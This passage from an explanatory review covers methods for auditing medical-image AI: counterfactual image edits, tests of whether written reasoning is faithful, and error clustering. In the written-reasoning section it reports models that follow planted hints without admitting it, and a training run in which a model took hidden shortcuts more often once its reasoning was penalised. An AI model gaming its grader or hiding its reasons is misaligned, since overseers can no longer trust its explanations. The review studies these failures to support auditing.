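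The colour test also shows that how often an attribute differs between paired images is a poor measure of its importance. Pinkness differed most often in the SIIM-ISIC pairs (42%), but the colour shift affected DeepDerm most. DeGrave and colleagues warn that frequency also depends on how many images an attribute applies to, the generator's tendencies and how easily dermatologists notice a change.

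Deciding whether an attribute is irrelevant is harder than finding it. The dermatologists found no established guideline that uses brown spots on the surrounding skin. But in the doctoral dissertation *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, DeGrave (2024) cites later evidence that sun damage is more common around melanomas than around benign moles, so these spots may be a real clue. DeGrave also says the method suits large audits and doesn't directly apply to decisions about single patients.

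### StylEx: one attribute at a time

A pair of images from the dermatology audit can differ in several ways at once, and a reviewer may notice only the most obvious one. A team at Google tried to avoid this by separating the attributes before anyone looked at them. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, describe four steps:

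1. Train a classifier, and continue only if it scores above about 0.8 on the scale where 0.5 is guessing. A classifier that has learned nothing has nothing to explain.
2. Train a generator, StylEx, to redraw the same images. Its training penalises any redrawn image that the classifier judges differently from the original, so the generator has to reproduce details that matter to the classifier.
3. Change the generator's internal settings one at a time and record how much the prediction moves.
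4. Show the most influential settings to a panel of experts as pairs of images.

The third step works because each setting of this type of generator tends to control one visible property. For setting j, the software computes

Δⱼ = f(G(s + kσⱼeⱼ)) − f(G(s))

where s is the list of settings for one image, σⱼ is how much setting j normally varies, k is a fixed multiple, and eⱼ means that only setting j changes. StylEx ranks the settings by how many images have a prediction that moves by more than 0.15. It drops any setting that raises the prediction for some images and lowers it for others.

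Lang and colleagues applied this to eight tasks. The classifiers predicted cataracts, low haemoglobin and poorly controlled blood sugar from photographs of the outside of the eye; smoking, high blood pressure and sex from photographs of the retina; and race and whether the image was abnormal from chest X-rays. The panel included machine-learning engineers, social scientists, and an ophthalmologist or chest radiologist.

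Several attributes were well-known signs of disease, such as spokes in the lens for cataract and an enlarged heart for an abnormal X-ray. These served as a check that the method could find what it should. Others related more to who the patients were and how they had received care. Thicker eyeliner raised the predicted chance that a patient had low haemoglobin, and also that the patient was female. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, so the classifier had probably learned to use make-up as a sign of sex.

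For abnormal chest X-rays, one attribute was the exposure of the image, though the paper is inconsistent about whether over- or underexposure looked more abnormal. The panel suspected that portable machines explained the link, because staff use them at the bedsides of sicker patients and their exposure varies more. A model that learned this link would partly be detecting where staff chose to take the X-ray.

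Sometimes the direction of an effect surprised the panel. A pale ring around the cornea and high blood sugar both become more common with age, yet a thicker ring lowered the predicted chance of high blood sugar. The photographs came from a screening programme that refers its sickest patients elsewhere, so the panel suggested that the older patients who remained were unusually healthy. In the race task, a higher collarbone made the model less likely to predict "Black". The panel had expected the opposite, because higher collarbones are a sign of a bedside X-ray and Black patients in the United States are in hospital more often. It then noticed that bedside X-rays in the training data came disproportionately from White patients.

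Both explanations are plausible, but the panel proposed them after seeing the results and might have explained the opposite results equally well. Lang and colleagues therefore treat them as hypotheses and say that the method can't establish causes. They also report attributes that the experts could see changing but couldn't describe. For an auditor, the eyeliner finding is the most useful kind because it leads to an obvious next test, comparing predictions for the same people with and without make-up.

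### Changing the suspected cue

The dermatology audit and StylEx established the basic procedure of altering an image until the prediction changes and having experts name the difference. An auditor who already has a suspect can skip the naming. Weng and colleagues proposed "shortcut counterfactuals", which add or remove a pacemaker, a chest drain or a ruler beside a mole, and measure how the diagnosis changes. Because these objects are usually small, the method works out a mask M as it edits and restores the original pixels everywhere else:

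new image = edited image × M + original image × (1 − M)

Masking can't test a suspected cue that affects the whole image. For example, the view of a chest X-ray (front to back or back to front) affects the apparent size and position of almost everything. RadCF, a generator from *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026), can change the view. It converts an X-ray into random-looking noise, using the recorded view and the patient's sex, age and effusion status (whether there is fluid around the lung). It then reverses the process from the same noise, but with a different view specified. The noise is supposed to hold everything particular to the patient, so the new image should show the same chest from the other direction.

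To test RadCF as an audit tool, Xing and colleagues trained classifiers to detect effusion, using data with a planted link between X-ray view and effusion at ten levels of strength. At the lowest level, 18% of the back-to-front X-rays and 10% of the front-to-back ones showed effusion. At the highest, 81% and 0.6% did. The researchers then changed the view of every test image and counted how often the classifier's answer changed.

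The share of images whose answer changed rose at every level, from 11% at the lowest to 47% at the highest. The classifiers' scores on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, so an ordinary test on similarly biased data would not have exposed the problem. Splitting the test set by view and disease could have exposed it, but at the highest level only 31 of the 5,904 images were front-to-back X-rays with fluid. RadCF can create images with the missing combinations.

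The 11% is not a reliable estimate of a fair model's error rate. The lowest level still had a link between view and disease, so the classifiers at that level may have used the view a little. Some answers may also have changed because RadCF altered more than the view.

Xing and colleagues also used the altered images to make a model less reliant on the X-ray view. They added X-rays with altered views to the most biased training set. Changing the view then altered 11.5% of the model's answers, compared with 59.3% for the untreated model in that experiment.

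Removing a support device is a more relevant edit for the pneumothorax model. On a Brazilian set of X-rays, RadCF succeeded in 73% of its attempts to add or remove devices, as judged by a separate classifier. If an auditor uses this tool to remove drains and the prediction stays the same, the model may not rely on drains, or the edit may have failed to remove them, so someone has to look at the images before drawing a conclusion.

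### Whole microscope slides

*SCALE* edits pathology slides tile by tile, starting with the tiles that have the highest attention weight in the audited model. It selects the sparse feature most strongly associated with the target diagnosis and moves the tile's representation towards typical examples of that feature. A generator then draws tissue to match the new representation. *SCALE* edits in overlapping windows so that each edit blends into its neighbours, which cuts the measured discontinuity at the borders by about 80% compared with separate edits. This matters for an audit because a model could react to the seams.

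Across nine changes of diagnosis tested on 134 slides, the amount of editing needed varied widely. In slides with Gleason pattern 4, changing about 1% of the tissue tiles was enough to raise the predicted probability of pattern 5 above 0.9. Changing the prediction from normal colon to cancer took about 6% of the tiles. For head and neck cancer, changing the prediction from "no papillomavirus" to "papillomavirus" took half of the tiles, and the probability reached only about 0.7 when the software had edited all of them. The model may use evidence that these edits don't reproduce, or the edits may be poor imitations of virus-related tissue, and the prediction alone can't show which.

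Two of six pathologists reviewed each of 30 cases without knowing how the researchers had made the images. In 58 of 60 assessments, they judged that the edited image matched the target diagnosis better than the original did. In 55 of 60, they found it more plausible than the results of two simpler methods, one of which changed a single sparse feature and often produced unintended changes or visible damage. These judgments show that the edits mostly depict what they are supposed to. The pathologists compared them with other artificial images, so the review didn't test whether they could pass for real tissue. The published examples also don't test whether *SCALE* would find an unknown shortcut, because they move tissue towards patterns that pathologists already know.

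### Did the generator cause the change?

All of these methods except the colour shift depend on a generator, which is itself an opaque neural network. If the generator removes a drain and also makes the collapsed lung look slightly healthier, a fall in the pneumothorax score doesn't show that the model being reviewed relies on the drain.

Such side effects do happen. After RadCF changed the view, a separate classifier found the patient's original effusion status in only 73% of images. The classifier's own error probably explains some of the misses, since it found the original status in 83% of images after RadCF changed the patient's age. But the gap between the two figures suggests that changing the view often disturbs the signs of fluid too. In the dermatology audit, "malignant" versions sometimes had darker skin all over. DeGrave and colleagues could not tell whether this meant a darker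 skin tone or dimmer lighting, which would call for different remedies.

Realism is only part of what an auditor needs from an altered image, because an image can look real and still differ from the original in several features when the auditor wanted to change only one. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging* reports that eye specialists could hardly distinguish its images from real ones. In *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026), a radiologist with over 35 years' experience rated 70 altered mammograms and 30 real ones without knowing which were which. The radiologist often gave both groups middling marks for realism, although the edits introduced some visible differences.

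A better way to check whether the generator's side effects explain the changed answers is to keep the generator the same and vary the model. In the RadCF experiment, one generator changed the view for classifiers at all ten levels of bias. Its side effects could explain a steady rate of changed answers, but they can't easily explain a rise in that rate from 11% to 47%. The mix of test images also varied with the level of bias, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. A hospital with a single finished product can't make this comparison because it has no series of models with known bias.

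Xing and colleagues also ran the classifiers on control images, which were X-rays that they had mirrored, shifted slightly or changed in colour. These controls test whether a classifier is unstable in general, but they don't contain any of the generator's artefacts. A more relevant control is to put an X-ray through the generator without requesting any change and check whether the prediction stays the same. When no change was requested, RadCF's images differed very little from the originals, with a median of 0.017 on LPIPS, a measure of visible difference where 0 means identical.

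If the same generator supplies the images for both repairing and auditing a model, the model could learn to recognise patterns specific to that generator and appear to have lost the shortcut. An independent generator can guard against this, so Xing and colleagues used one version of RadCF for the repair and another for the audit. This helps, but both versions use the same basic design, so they may share some faults. The results also depend on which classifier is used to check whether RadCF successfully added or removed fluid. Across six classifiers, the measured success rate for the same images ranged from 32% to 47%.

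### Edits without a generator

*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) responds to the objection by removing the generator. Its method takes evidence from real images that the model has already classified as diseased.

The software first covers different parts of each diseased image and reruns the model to find a small set of pixels that is enough by itself to produce the diagnosis. The stricter version also requires that covering these pixels removes the diagnosis. Given a scan that the model classifies as healthy, the software finds the most similar diseased scan and lists the brightness values of the pixels it identified there. It then marks a small rectangle on the healthy scan and shifts the brightness of each pixel inside it, in steps, towards the nearest value on the list. It reruns the model after each step and stops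 when the prediction changes. If the prediction never changes, it tries a larger rectangle.

The researchers tested this on 560 brain MRI images and 277 skin images that existing models had classified as negative. The stricter version changed the prediction for 85% of the brain images within an LPIPS distance of 0.25, and for 67% of the skin images within 0.48. Two generator-based methods succeeded less often at these distances. On the skin images, they succeeded more often than the stricter version at larger distances, but some of their results showed what looked like a completely different lesion. One of the generators had learned to turn every scan into much the same picture, which changed the prediction but explained very little about any particular patient.

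An auditor can trace each edit back to a region of a real image. If the region that supplied the pixels contains a chest drain, that is a strong hint about what the model uses. The edit is harder to interpret, because the method copies brightness values and not their arrangement. A patch given a tumour's brightness therefore lacks its shape, and may be as unfamiliar to the model as the grey squares in a covering test. Kelly and colleagues accept this, arguing that auditors need to know what changes the model's answer, whether or not the image is medically plausible. Their argument is reasonable when the aim is to show that a model is easy to fool, but such edits are weaker evidence of what it relies on in real patients. Kelly and colleagues have not yet tested whether clinicians find the images useful for audits.

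## Does a written explanation report how the model reached its answer?

Reviewers who are shown a pair of altered images have to describe the difference themselves. A language model can write an explanation for them, such as "There is a visible lung edge on the right, with no lung markings beyond it, so this is a pneumothorax." A doctor can read that in seconds and compare it with the X-ray. How much the explanation reveals about the representation depends on which model wrote it and whether it came before or after the answer.

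### Reasoning, justification and commentary

A language model writes one token at a time and computes each new token from everything before it: the image, the question and its own text so far. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. With x for the image and question, c for the text and y for the answer, the order is

x → c, then (x, c) → y

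The sentence about the lung edge is part of the input to the answer, so it can influence the answer. But x is also in the input, and the model could answer "yes" based on a chest drain without using the sentence. A 30-word explanation can also describe very little of a representation with thousands of numbers.

A model can also answer first and justify itself when someone asks why:

x → y, then (x, y) → c

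Here the model wrote its explanation after it had answered, so the text could not have influenced the answer. The model may still have information about how it reached the answer, so the explanation could be accurate. But it could equally well list the reasons radiologists usually give for a pneumothorax, and the reader would have no way to tell the difference.

Sometimes a language model comments on a separate classifier's prediction, as in one dermatology experiment. The language model receives the classifier's label and score, and perhaps the image, but usually not z. Suppose one classifier detects collapsed lungs, another detects drains, and both give the breathless patient 88%. The language model receives the same input in both cases, so its explanation can't depend on which classifier produced the score.

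That changes if the describing model receives the internal numbers themselves. Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026), in *What the model knows but does not say*, used such a system. One model turns another's internal numbers into text, and it is trained so that a third model can rebuild the numbers from the text alone. They cite a warning that these descriptions may reflect what the describing model already knows instead of what it read from the numbers.

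The review *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (October 2026) found no clinical study that compared a model's written reasoning with its internal representations. Researchers mostly test faithfulness without examining those representations, by changing something and seeing whether the answer changes.

### Changing one detail in the reasoning

Suppose a model has written that a lung edge is visible and answered "yes" to the question of whether there is a pneumothorax. A tester changes "visible" to "not visible", puts the edited text where the model's reasoning stood, and has the model write only the answer. If the answer becomes "no", the model used the statement. If it stays "yes", the model got its answer some other way. The tester also needs a control that rewords the reasoning and keeps every clinical fact. A model whose answer changes after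 that is merely unstable. The result is a share:

faithfulness score = (answers that change to what the edited text implies) / (cases where the edited text implies a different answer)

In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal and Mahanta ran this test in July 2026 on two models that read medical images, LLaVA-Med and a small version of MedGemma. Each model answered 1,000 questions from VQA-RAD, a public set of clinicians' questions about radiology images. The main results come from the about 520 questions per model that had a fixed choice of answers, nearly all yes-or-no. GPT-4o-mini edited one clinical detail in each piece of reasoning, such as a finding's side, size or presence, and stated which answer the edited version implied.

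The researchers gave the edited text back to the model either where its own reasoning would go or in the question under the label "Evidence", with an instruction to rely on it alone.

| | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Answer followed the edit, text in the position of the model's reasoning | 73.5% | 61.6% |
| Answer followed the edit, text labelled "Evidence" | 33.3% | 55.9% |
| Answer changed after rewording only, text in the position of the model's reasoning | 3.3% | 0.5% |
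| Answer changed after rewording only, text labelled "Evidence" | 1.7% | 2.8% |

The rewording control rules out instability as the main explanation. But the two methods of returning the text lead to opposite conclusions about LLaVA-Med, so a faithfulness score means little unless testers report which method they used.

Further controls used the "Evidence" version. Deleting the instruction to rely on the text lowered the share of changed answers from 55.9% to 46.9% for MedGemma, so part of its apparent use of the reasoning came from following that instruction. The deletion made no significant difference for LLaVA-Med. Replacing the image with a plain grey one raised the share from 55.9% to 68.3% for MedGemma and from 36.3% to 38.7% for LLaVA-Med, which suggests that the real image had sometimes kept the models from following a false statement. Another control kept the words identical and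 varied only the stated source. LLaVA-Med changed 38.0% of its answers when the label was "Evidence" but only 18.4% when it was "Your own earlier finding". These two labels made little difference for MedGemma, but it followed statements attributed to a "senior radiologist" slightly more often than those attributed to a "medical student" (46.1% against 42.5%).

Bhowal and Mahanta conclude that when a model scores well on the stricter test, the reasoning an auditor reads is what produced the answer. I think that wording needs two qualifications.

 

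The reasoning was short, about 11 words for LLaVA-Med and 30 for MedGemma, and it sometimes came close to restating the answer. One example from LLaVA-Med is "the cardiac silhouette appears to be enlarged in the image". If the question is whether the heart is enlarged, reversing that sentence amounts to giving the model the opposite answer and seeing whether the model repeats it.

The test also covers only the step from the text to the answer, and a shortcut can enter earlier. A model might write "visible lung edge" whenever an X-ray shows a drain, and then answer "yes" because of that phrase. Its answers would change to match every edit to the text, but the drain would never appear there. Bhowal and Mahanta designed a check of whether the image supports the reasoning but left it out of this run. That check would show only whether the statement is true, and the model could still have written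 a true statement because of the drain.

The results also varied by the type of detail edited. With the text in the position of the model's reasoning, answers followed edits to whether a finding was present in 86.0% of cases for LLaVA-Med and 74.3% for MedGemma. For edits to the side of the body, the figures were 17.2% and 47.4%. If this pattern is real, a doctor should be especially careful with "left" and "right", since a drain on the wrong side can injure a healthy lung. But the figures for side come from only 29 and 38 questions, some of which may not have depended on the side, and no radiologist checked GPT-4o-mini's implied answers.

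### Reasoning that the answer does not need

Longer reasoning on text-only questions looks much less connected to the answer. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 14 language models on four sets of medical exam questions. In one test, they changed a clinical detail in the question and had the model start again. In one case, they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness", but Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about the acute form and chose the same drug.

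Across the 11 models with reasoning available to examine, 72.9% of such edits left the answer the same and did not show up in the reasoning. The unchanged answers are mostly not errors, because two clinicians found that the original answer remained defensible after nearly all the edits they checked. But it is worrying that the new fact so rarely appeared in the reasoning, because a doctor who reads it would assume that the model had taken the patient's details into account.

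In another test, Xu and colleagues damaged the reasoning itself by cutting it short, deleting or reordering steps, or replacing a decisive word. The median change in accuracy was about zero. This seems to conflict with the VQA-RAD results, but the tests differ. Xu and colleagues left the full question in place, so a model could solve it again, and overall accuracy can stay the same when some answers become right and others become wrong. Bhowal and Mahanta reversed the one detail that settled a short question. A model that follows a plain statement of the answer but makes little use of the steps before it would produce both results.

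"Decorative" is also too strong a word for some models' reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B was 12.1 points less accurate when it reasoned first than when it answered directly, so writing the reasoning did affect its answers. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* that reasoning first often lowers accuracy on medical image questions too, and suggest that the later steps build on an early misreading of the image.

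Other studies remove the evidence that a model cites and count how often the answer changes. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) did this for six models on 150 exam questions, and only 23.3% of the cited concepts changed the answer when removed. This figure probably understates how much the models use what they cite. If a lung edge and missing lung markings are each enough for a diagnosis, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, even in a model that uses both. Redundant evidence could also explain why cited concepts mattered less for correct answers (21.2%) than for wrong ones (39.8%), since easy cases tend to have several signs of the same diagnosis. Bolla and colleagues suspect shortcuts instead, but their test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

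### Influences that the text leaves out

Auditors can learn more by planting an influence and checking whether the explanation mentions it. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) added a false hint to 100 medical exam questions, such as a line stating that the correct answer was option B, and tested three commercial models from 2025. ChatGPT-5 chose the hinted answer in 74% of cases, Claude 4.1 Opus in 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 85%. Without hints, the models had answered 86% to 92% of the questions correctly, so the hints caused most of these errors.

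ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it in 51% of cases but followed it about as often as the others. A hint in the question is a cruder influence than a drain on an X-ray, and a model may treat the hint as an instruction from the user. Still, the experiment shows that a model can give medical reasons for an answer it chose because of something else.

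Training can make such omissions more common. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that penalized the model for taking shortcuts, which are ways to earn a good grade without doing the task properly. The penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Wording related to shortcuts became 61% less common, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The run was small and not part of any released model. The penalty is the likely cause, because such wording stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, according to the safety card quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The Google run did not involve medicine, but a medical developer who rewards explanations for sounding right to doctors might get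 a similar result.

### What an unfaithful text is still good for

A doctor could reasonably say that she doesn't need the model's true reasons. The sentence about the lung edge is a claim about her patient, and she can check it by looking at the right side of the X-ray. Xu and colleagues call reasoning decorative if it doesn't drive the answer, but they accept that it may still help a reader check the answer.

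This reply holds for a single patient. If the doctor finds the lung edge, she has evidence of a pneumothorax, just as she would if a textbook had suggested looking for it. If she finds a fold of skin instead, she has a reason to doubt the answer. The explanation serves as a checklist, and it is most useful when each item is specific enough that a check could show it to be wrong. It doesn't help with findings the model left out, and a doctor in a hurry may assume the items have already been checked. Experiments with doctors are needed to tell whether such explanations improve decisions, and one in radiology has compared formats of language-model explanation.

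Linking each statement in an explanation to a marked region of the image should make the statement quicker to check, but the link can fail. *S-Chain* (2025) reports that models trained with regions written as coordinates often named the right kind of anatomy but gave the coordinates little weight, which led to invented or incomplete reasoning.

An auditor needs to know how the model will do on other patients, and a true statement about one patient doesn't show that. Suppose the drain-dependent model correctly describes a lung edge in all 80 patients who have both a pneumothorax and a drain. Doctors could confirm all 80 explanations, and the model would still miss most pneumothoraces in patients without a drain. Collecting heat maps can help expose this dependence, but collecting 300 written explanations won't if the model never mentions drains.

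An auditor can use the explanations to form hypotheses about what the model relies on, then test them by editing the image. Suppose erasing the drain changes the answer in 40 of 100 X-rays, and only 2 of the 40 original explanations mentioned a drain. If the edit changed nothing else, the model depended on the drain in those 40 cases, and a doctor reading the explanations could have learned this in only 2 of them.

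## How does an auditor find errors, and how often does the search succeed?

Erasing the drain tests a suspicion that somebody already has. In the real case behind the drain example, a radiologist formed that suspicion by looking through a model's mistakes. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, studied a public copy of a well-known chest X-ray model. Its overall AUROC for pneumothorax, a score on which 0.5 is guessing, was 0.87, close to the published figure. The radiologist noticed that many of the cases it missed had no chest drain. To check, a radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax case in the test set and found drains in 80% of them. The model scored 0.94 on cases with a drain and only 0.77 on cases without one.

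Researchers use the term "hidden stratification" when the data contain groups of patients that aren't identified by any label, and the model does much worse on some of these groups than it does overall.

### The audit in seven steps

Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, turned this kind of search into a procedure for hospitals and developers. Combined with the explanation formats and tests from other research, it runs roughly as follows:

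1. **State the intended use.** If the model is supposed to find new pneumothoraces in an emergency department, its results on patients who already have drains hardly matter. Auditors also rank the possible errors by how severe, how frequent and how hard to notice they are.
2. **Collect the errors.** Auditors gather false alarms and missed cases, along with correct cases for comparison. Liu and colleagues also count a correct answer as an error if the model clearly reached it in a flawed way, because it probably means more errors later.
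3. **Group the errors.** Auditors sort the cases by recorded facts, such as age or scanner, or by how close their representations are.
4. **Read each group in a suitable format.** Heat maps can show a small object, altered images can show a change in texture or colour, and sparse features may reveal a cue that nobody suspected.
5. **Write down a hypothesis.** It should be specific enough to fail, for example "erasing the drain will reverse the prediction in at least a quarter of the X-rays that show one".
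6. **Test it by intervention.** Auditors change the suspected cue, keep everything else as constant as they can, and rerun the model.
7. **Confirm it on new data.** The pattern has to appear in patients who played no part in suggesting it.

The last three steps protect against mistaking chance results for real errors. Suppose an auditor compares 20 groups of patients using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If the tests are independent and the model works equally well for everyone, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Liu and colleagues therefore treat a poor result in a subgroup as a lead to check in a larger sample.

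A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of sensitivity. A model that finds 5 of 20 pneumothoraces without a drain has an estimated sensitivity of 25%, with a 95% uncertainty range of about 11% to 47%. If it finds 50 of 200, the range narrows to about 20% to 31%.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the procedure with an audit of a model that detects hip fractures. While reviewing the model's errors, the auditor saw many patients with abnormal bones or joints, such as those with Paget's disease. Extra labelling of all such hips in the data showed an error rate of 50%, compared with 2.5% overall. A developer could retrain the model with more of these cases. A hospital can't, but it can stop using the model for these patients if staff can identify them beforehand.

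### Grouping errors

Splitting results by recorded facts is easy to do and explain, but it can reveal only failures related to those facts. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically important failures often don't correspond to the information developers have. A specialist can add the missing labels. In another test by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, a radiologist labelled fracture types on pelvic X-rays. The model found 98.1% of all hip fractures but only 90.0% of subtle ones and 91.1% of those through the neck of the thigh bone. Such labelling takes a lot of specialist time and still misses any group the specialist didn't think of.

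Grouping by closeness in the representation needs no labels beyond the diagnosis. The researchers used k-means, a standard method that starts with k centre points, assigns each image to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats. The aim is to make this sum small:

Σᵢ ‖zᵢ − c(i)‖²

Here zᵢ is the representation of image i and c(i) is the centre of its group. They applied the method to all test X-rays with a pneumothorax, tried two to five groups, and picked a pair of groups with very different error rates. A drain was visible in 17% of X-rays in the high-error group and 84% in the low-error group. A person who looked at ten images from each group would see about two drains in the first and eight in the second, which should be enough to make them ask whether the errors are related to drains.

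The same method failed on X-rays of arms and legs. The model scored 0.98 on images with metal implants and 0.76 on images with degenerative joint disease. But images with joint disease made up 12% of the high-error group and 8% of the low-error group, so the two groups would have looked much the same to a reviewer.

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) offers a reason to expect such failures. Training pushes a network to ignore variation that is irrelevant to the label, so images that the network misclassifies because of their noise pattern, for example, may not end up close together. This objection is probably weaker for shortcuts. A chest drain helps to predict the label in the training data, so training should preserve it in the representation. If so, clustering is better suited to finding shortcuts than to finding problems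 with image quality.

### What each level of access permits

How much of this an auditor can do depends on what the developer provides.

| Access | What it permits |
|---|---|
| Predictions only | Comparing groups of patients; covering or editing the input; LIME and SHAP |
| Representations as well | Clustering errors; finding similar cases; testing what a simple classifier can read from the representation; training a sparse autoencoder |
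| Weights as well | Grad-CAM and TCAV; setting a feature to zero inside the model and rerunning the rest |

A hospital that buys a finished product usually has access only to its predictions. The hospital could still encode its own images with a public foundation model and cluster those representations, but the clusters would reflect similarity under the public model's encoder, which may differ from similarity under the product's encoder.

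Liu and colleagues argue that running a model on new cases gives most of the benefit of having its code and weights. Some evidence from small models supports this. In *Computation, not weight access* (2026), Zhiyu Liu and Xinyu Yang had language models audit simulated clinical networks of up to 38,401 weights. When given a tool for running calculations, the language models did as well without seeing the weights as with them. The result may not carry over to image encoders, which are much larger and take unnamed pixels as inputs. Predictions alone are enough to test a suspicion about a drain, but forming that suspicion may be harder without the representation.

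### Information that is present but unused

An auditor with access to a model's representations can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect drains from them. If the probe succeeds, it shows that the representations contain information about drains, but not that the model relies on that information. In the OSCAR experiments, a probe could detect the patient's sex even from the balanced model's representations.

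*PhysioTRACE* (Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues, 2026) tested the difference directly with electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity as voltages between electrodes on the scalp and a reference. Changing the reference changes the curves but not the brain activity, and software can convert a recording from one reference to another. The researchers made three versions of every recording, each with a different reference. In their worked example, a probe identified the reference from the representation with 93.3% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

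They then trained two kinds of classifier on the same representations to separate abnormal recordings from normal ones. In the training data for the exposed classifier, one reference went with abnormal recordings more often than the others did. For the control classifier, reference and diagnosis were unrelated. The researchers tested both on the same 185 recordings and changed only how much each version counted:

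weight = (desired share of this combination of diagnosis and reference) / (its actual share in the test set)

An auditor could use the same method for drains. In the hypothetical test set from the first section, the model finds all 80 pneumothoraces with a drain but only 5 of the 20 without one. To reverse the proportions without changing any images, the auditor gives each X-ray with a drain a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and each one without a drain a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The share of cases found then drops from 85% to (80 × 0.25 + 5 × 4)/100 = 40%.

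For the EEGs, the AUROC values were:

| Link between reference and diagnosis in the test | Exposed classifier | Control classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in the exposed classifier's training | 0.828 | 0.768 |
| None | 0.722 | 0.768 |
| Reversed | 0.599 | 0.768 |

The measure of reliance is the exposed classifier's fall minus the control's, about 0.23 − 0 = 0.23. Both classifiers received identical representations, so the probe's 93.3% could not have shown which one used the reference. The effect also appears in single recordings. For one normal recording, the exposed classifier gave a 76% probability of abnormality with one reference and 14% and 19% with the other two, while the control classifier gave 32% to 36% for all three.

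The researchers then removed the two directions in the representation that best captured the reference, without changing either classifier. The measure of reliance fell to −0.002, while removing random pairs left it between 0.221 and 0.231. Ordinary accuracy hardly changed. This is good evidence that the exposed classifier was using those two directions.

The researchers had created that shortcut themselves. They also examined 8,888 heart recordings (ECGs) from two devices, where 82% of the recordings from one device were normal, compared with 29% from the other. A probe could identify the device more easily from the encoder ECGFounder than from CLEF-Small (scores of 0.96 and 0.90 within each diagnosis), but reliance on the device was greater with CLEF-Small (0.060 against 0.023). An auditor who used the probe scores to rank the two encoders by reliance on the device would have put them in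 the wrong order.

Removing the device direction eliminated 91% of the reliance for ECGFounder with almost no loss of performance. For CLEF-Small it eliminated 63% but lowered the AUROC by 0.039. The researchers had set a limit of 0.01 for that drop, so they rejected the repair. A classifier that received only age, sex and year of recording had a reliance of 0.061, so much of the apparent device effect probably reflects which patients each device recorded.

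### Planting flaws to measure the search

An auditor who reports five errors in a real model can't say what share of its errors that is, because nobody has the full list. Researchers therefore plant a known flaw and count how often auditors find it, as in the green-dot test. They also need to include sound models, to count false alarms, and avoid clues that reveal the flaw. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes planting demographic biases in models that answer medical questions and giving an AI auditor ten sample answers to start from. If the samples with the bias were all wrong and the others all right, the auditor could find the bias by looking at what the wrong answers had in common, so the researchers matched the accuracy of the two groups.

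An early test suggested that people struggle to act on what explanations reveal. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network on pictures in which every bird had a sky background and every dog a bamboo forest. Heat maps correctly highlighted the backgrounds. In a separate task, 54 people viewed predictions and heat maps from dog-breed models and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend each model for sale. The median rating for a model with a background shortcut was 2 or 3, depending on the type of heat map. Most participants said the map did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended the model anyway. They rejected a model trained on wrong labels more firmly, mostly because they could see that its predictions were wrong.

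A larger study asked what happens when nobody has told the reviewer what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of training images. They confirmed that a model relied on the cue by adding it to new images:

shortcut score = (images that switch to the cue's class when the cue is added) / (images without the cue that the model had put in another class)

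The researchers classified models above 0.85 as flawed and models below 0.1 as sound. On hand X-rays with a hospital tag, heat maps from the flawed model highlighted the tag. But heat maps from a sound model often highlighted it too, so a reviewer could easily conclude that a model relied on the tag when it did not. None of the methods worked reliably for the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

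Two hundred people then rated dog-breed models on the same scale from 1 to 5. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts and told the other group nothing. The medians were:

| Format | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
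| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, heat maps and concept scores lowered the flawed model's median rating from 4 to 3. That is the middle of the scale, and an undecided reviewer won't necessarily stop a hospital from using the model. Only participants with both a warning and concept scores leaned towards rejection. The participants judged dog breeds, so radiologists looking at X-rays might do better, at least with familiar cues such as drains. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts.

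### AI systems as auditors

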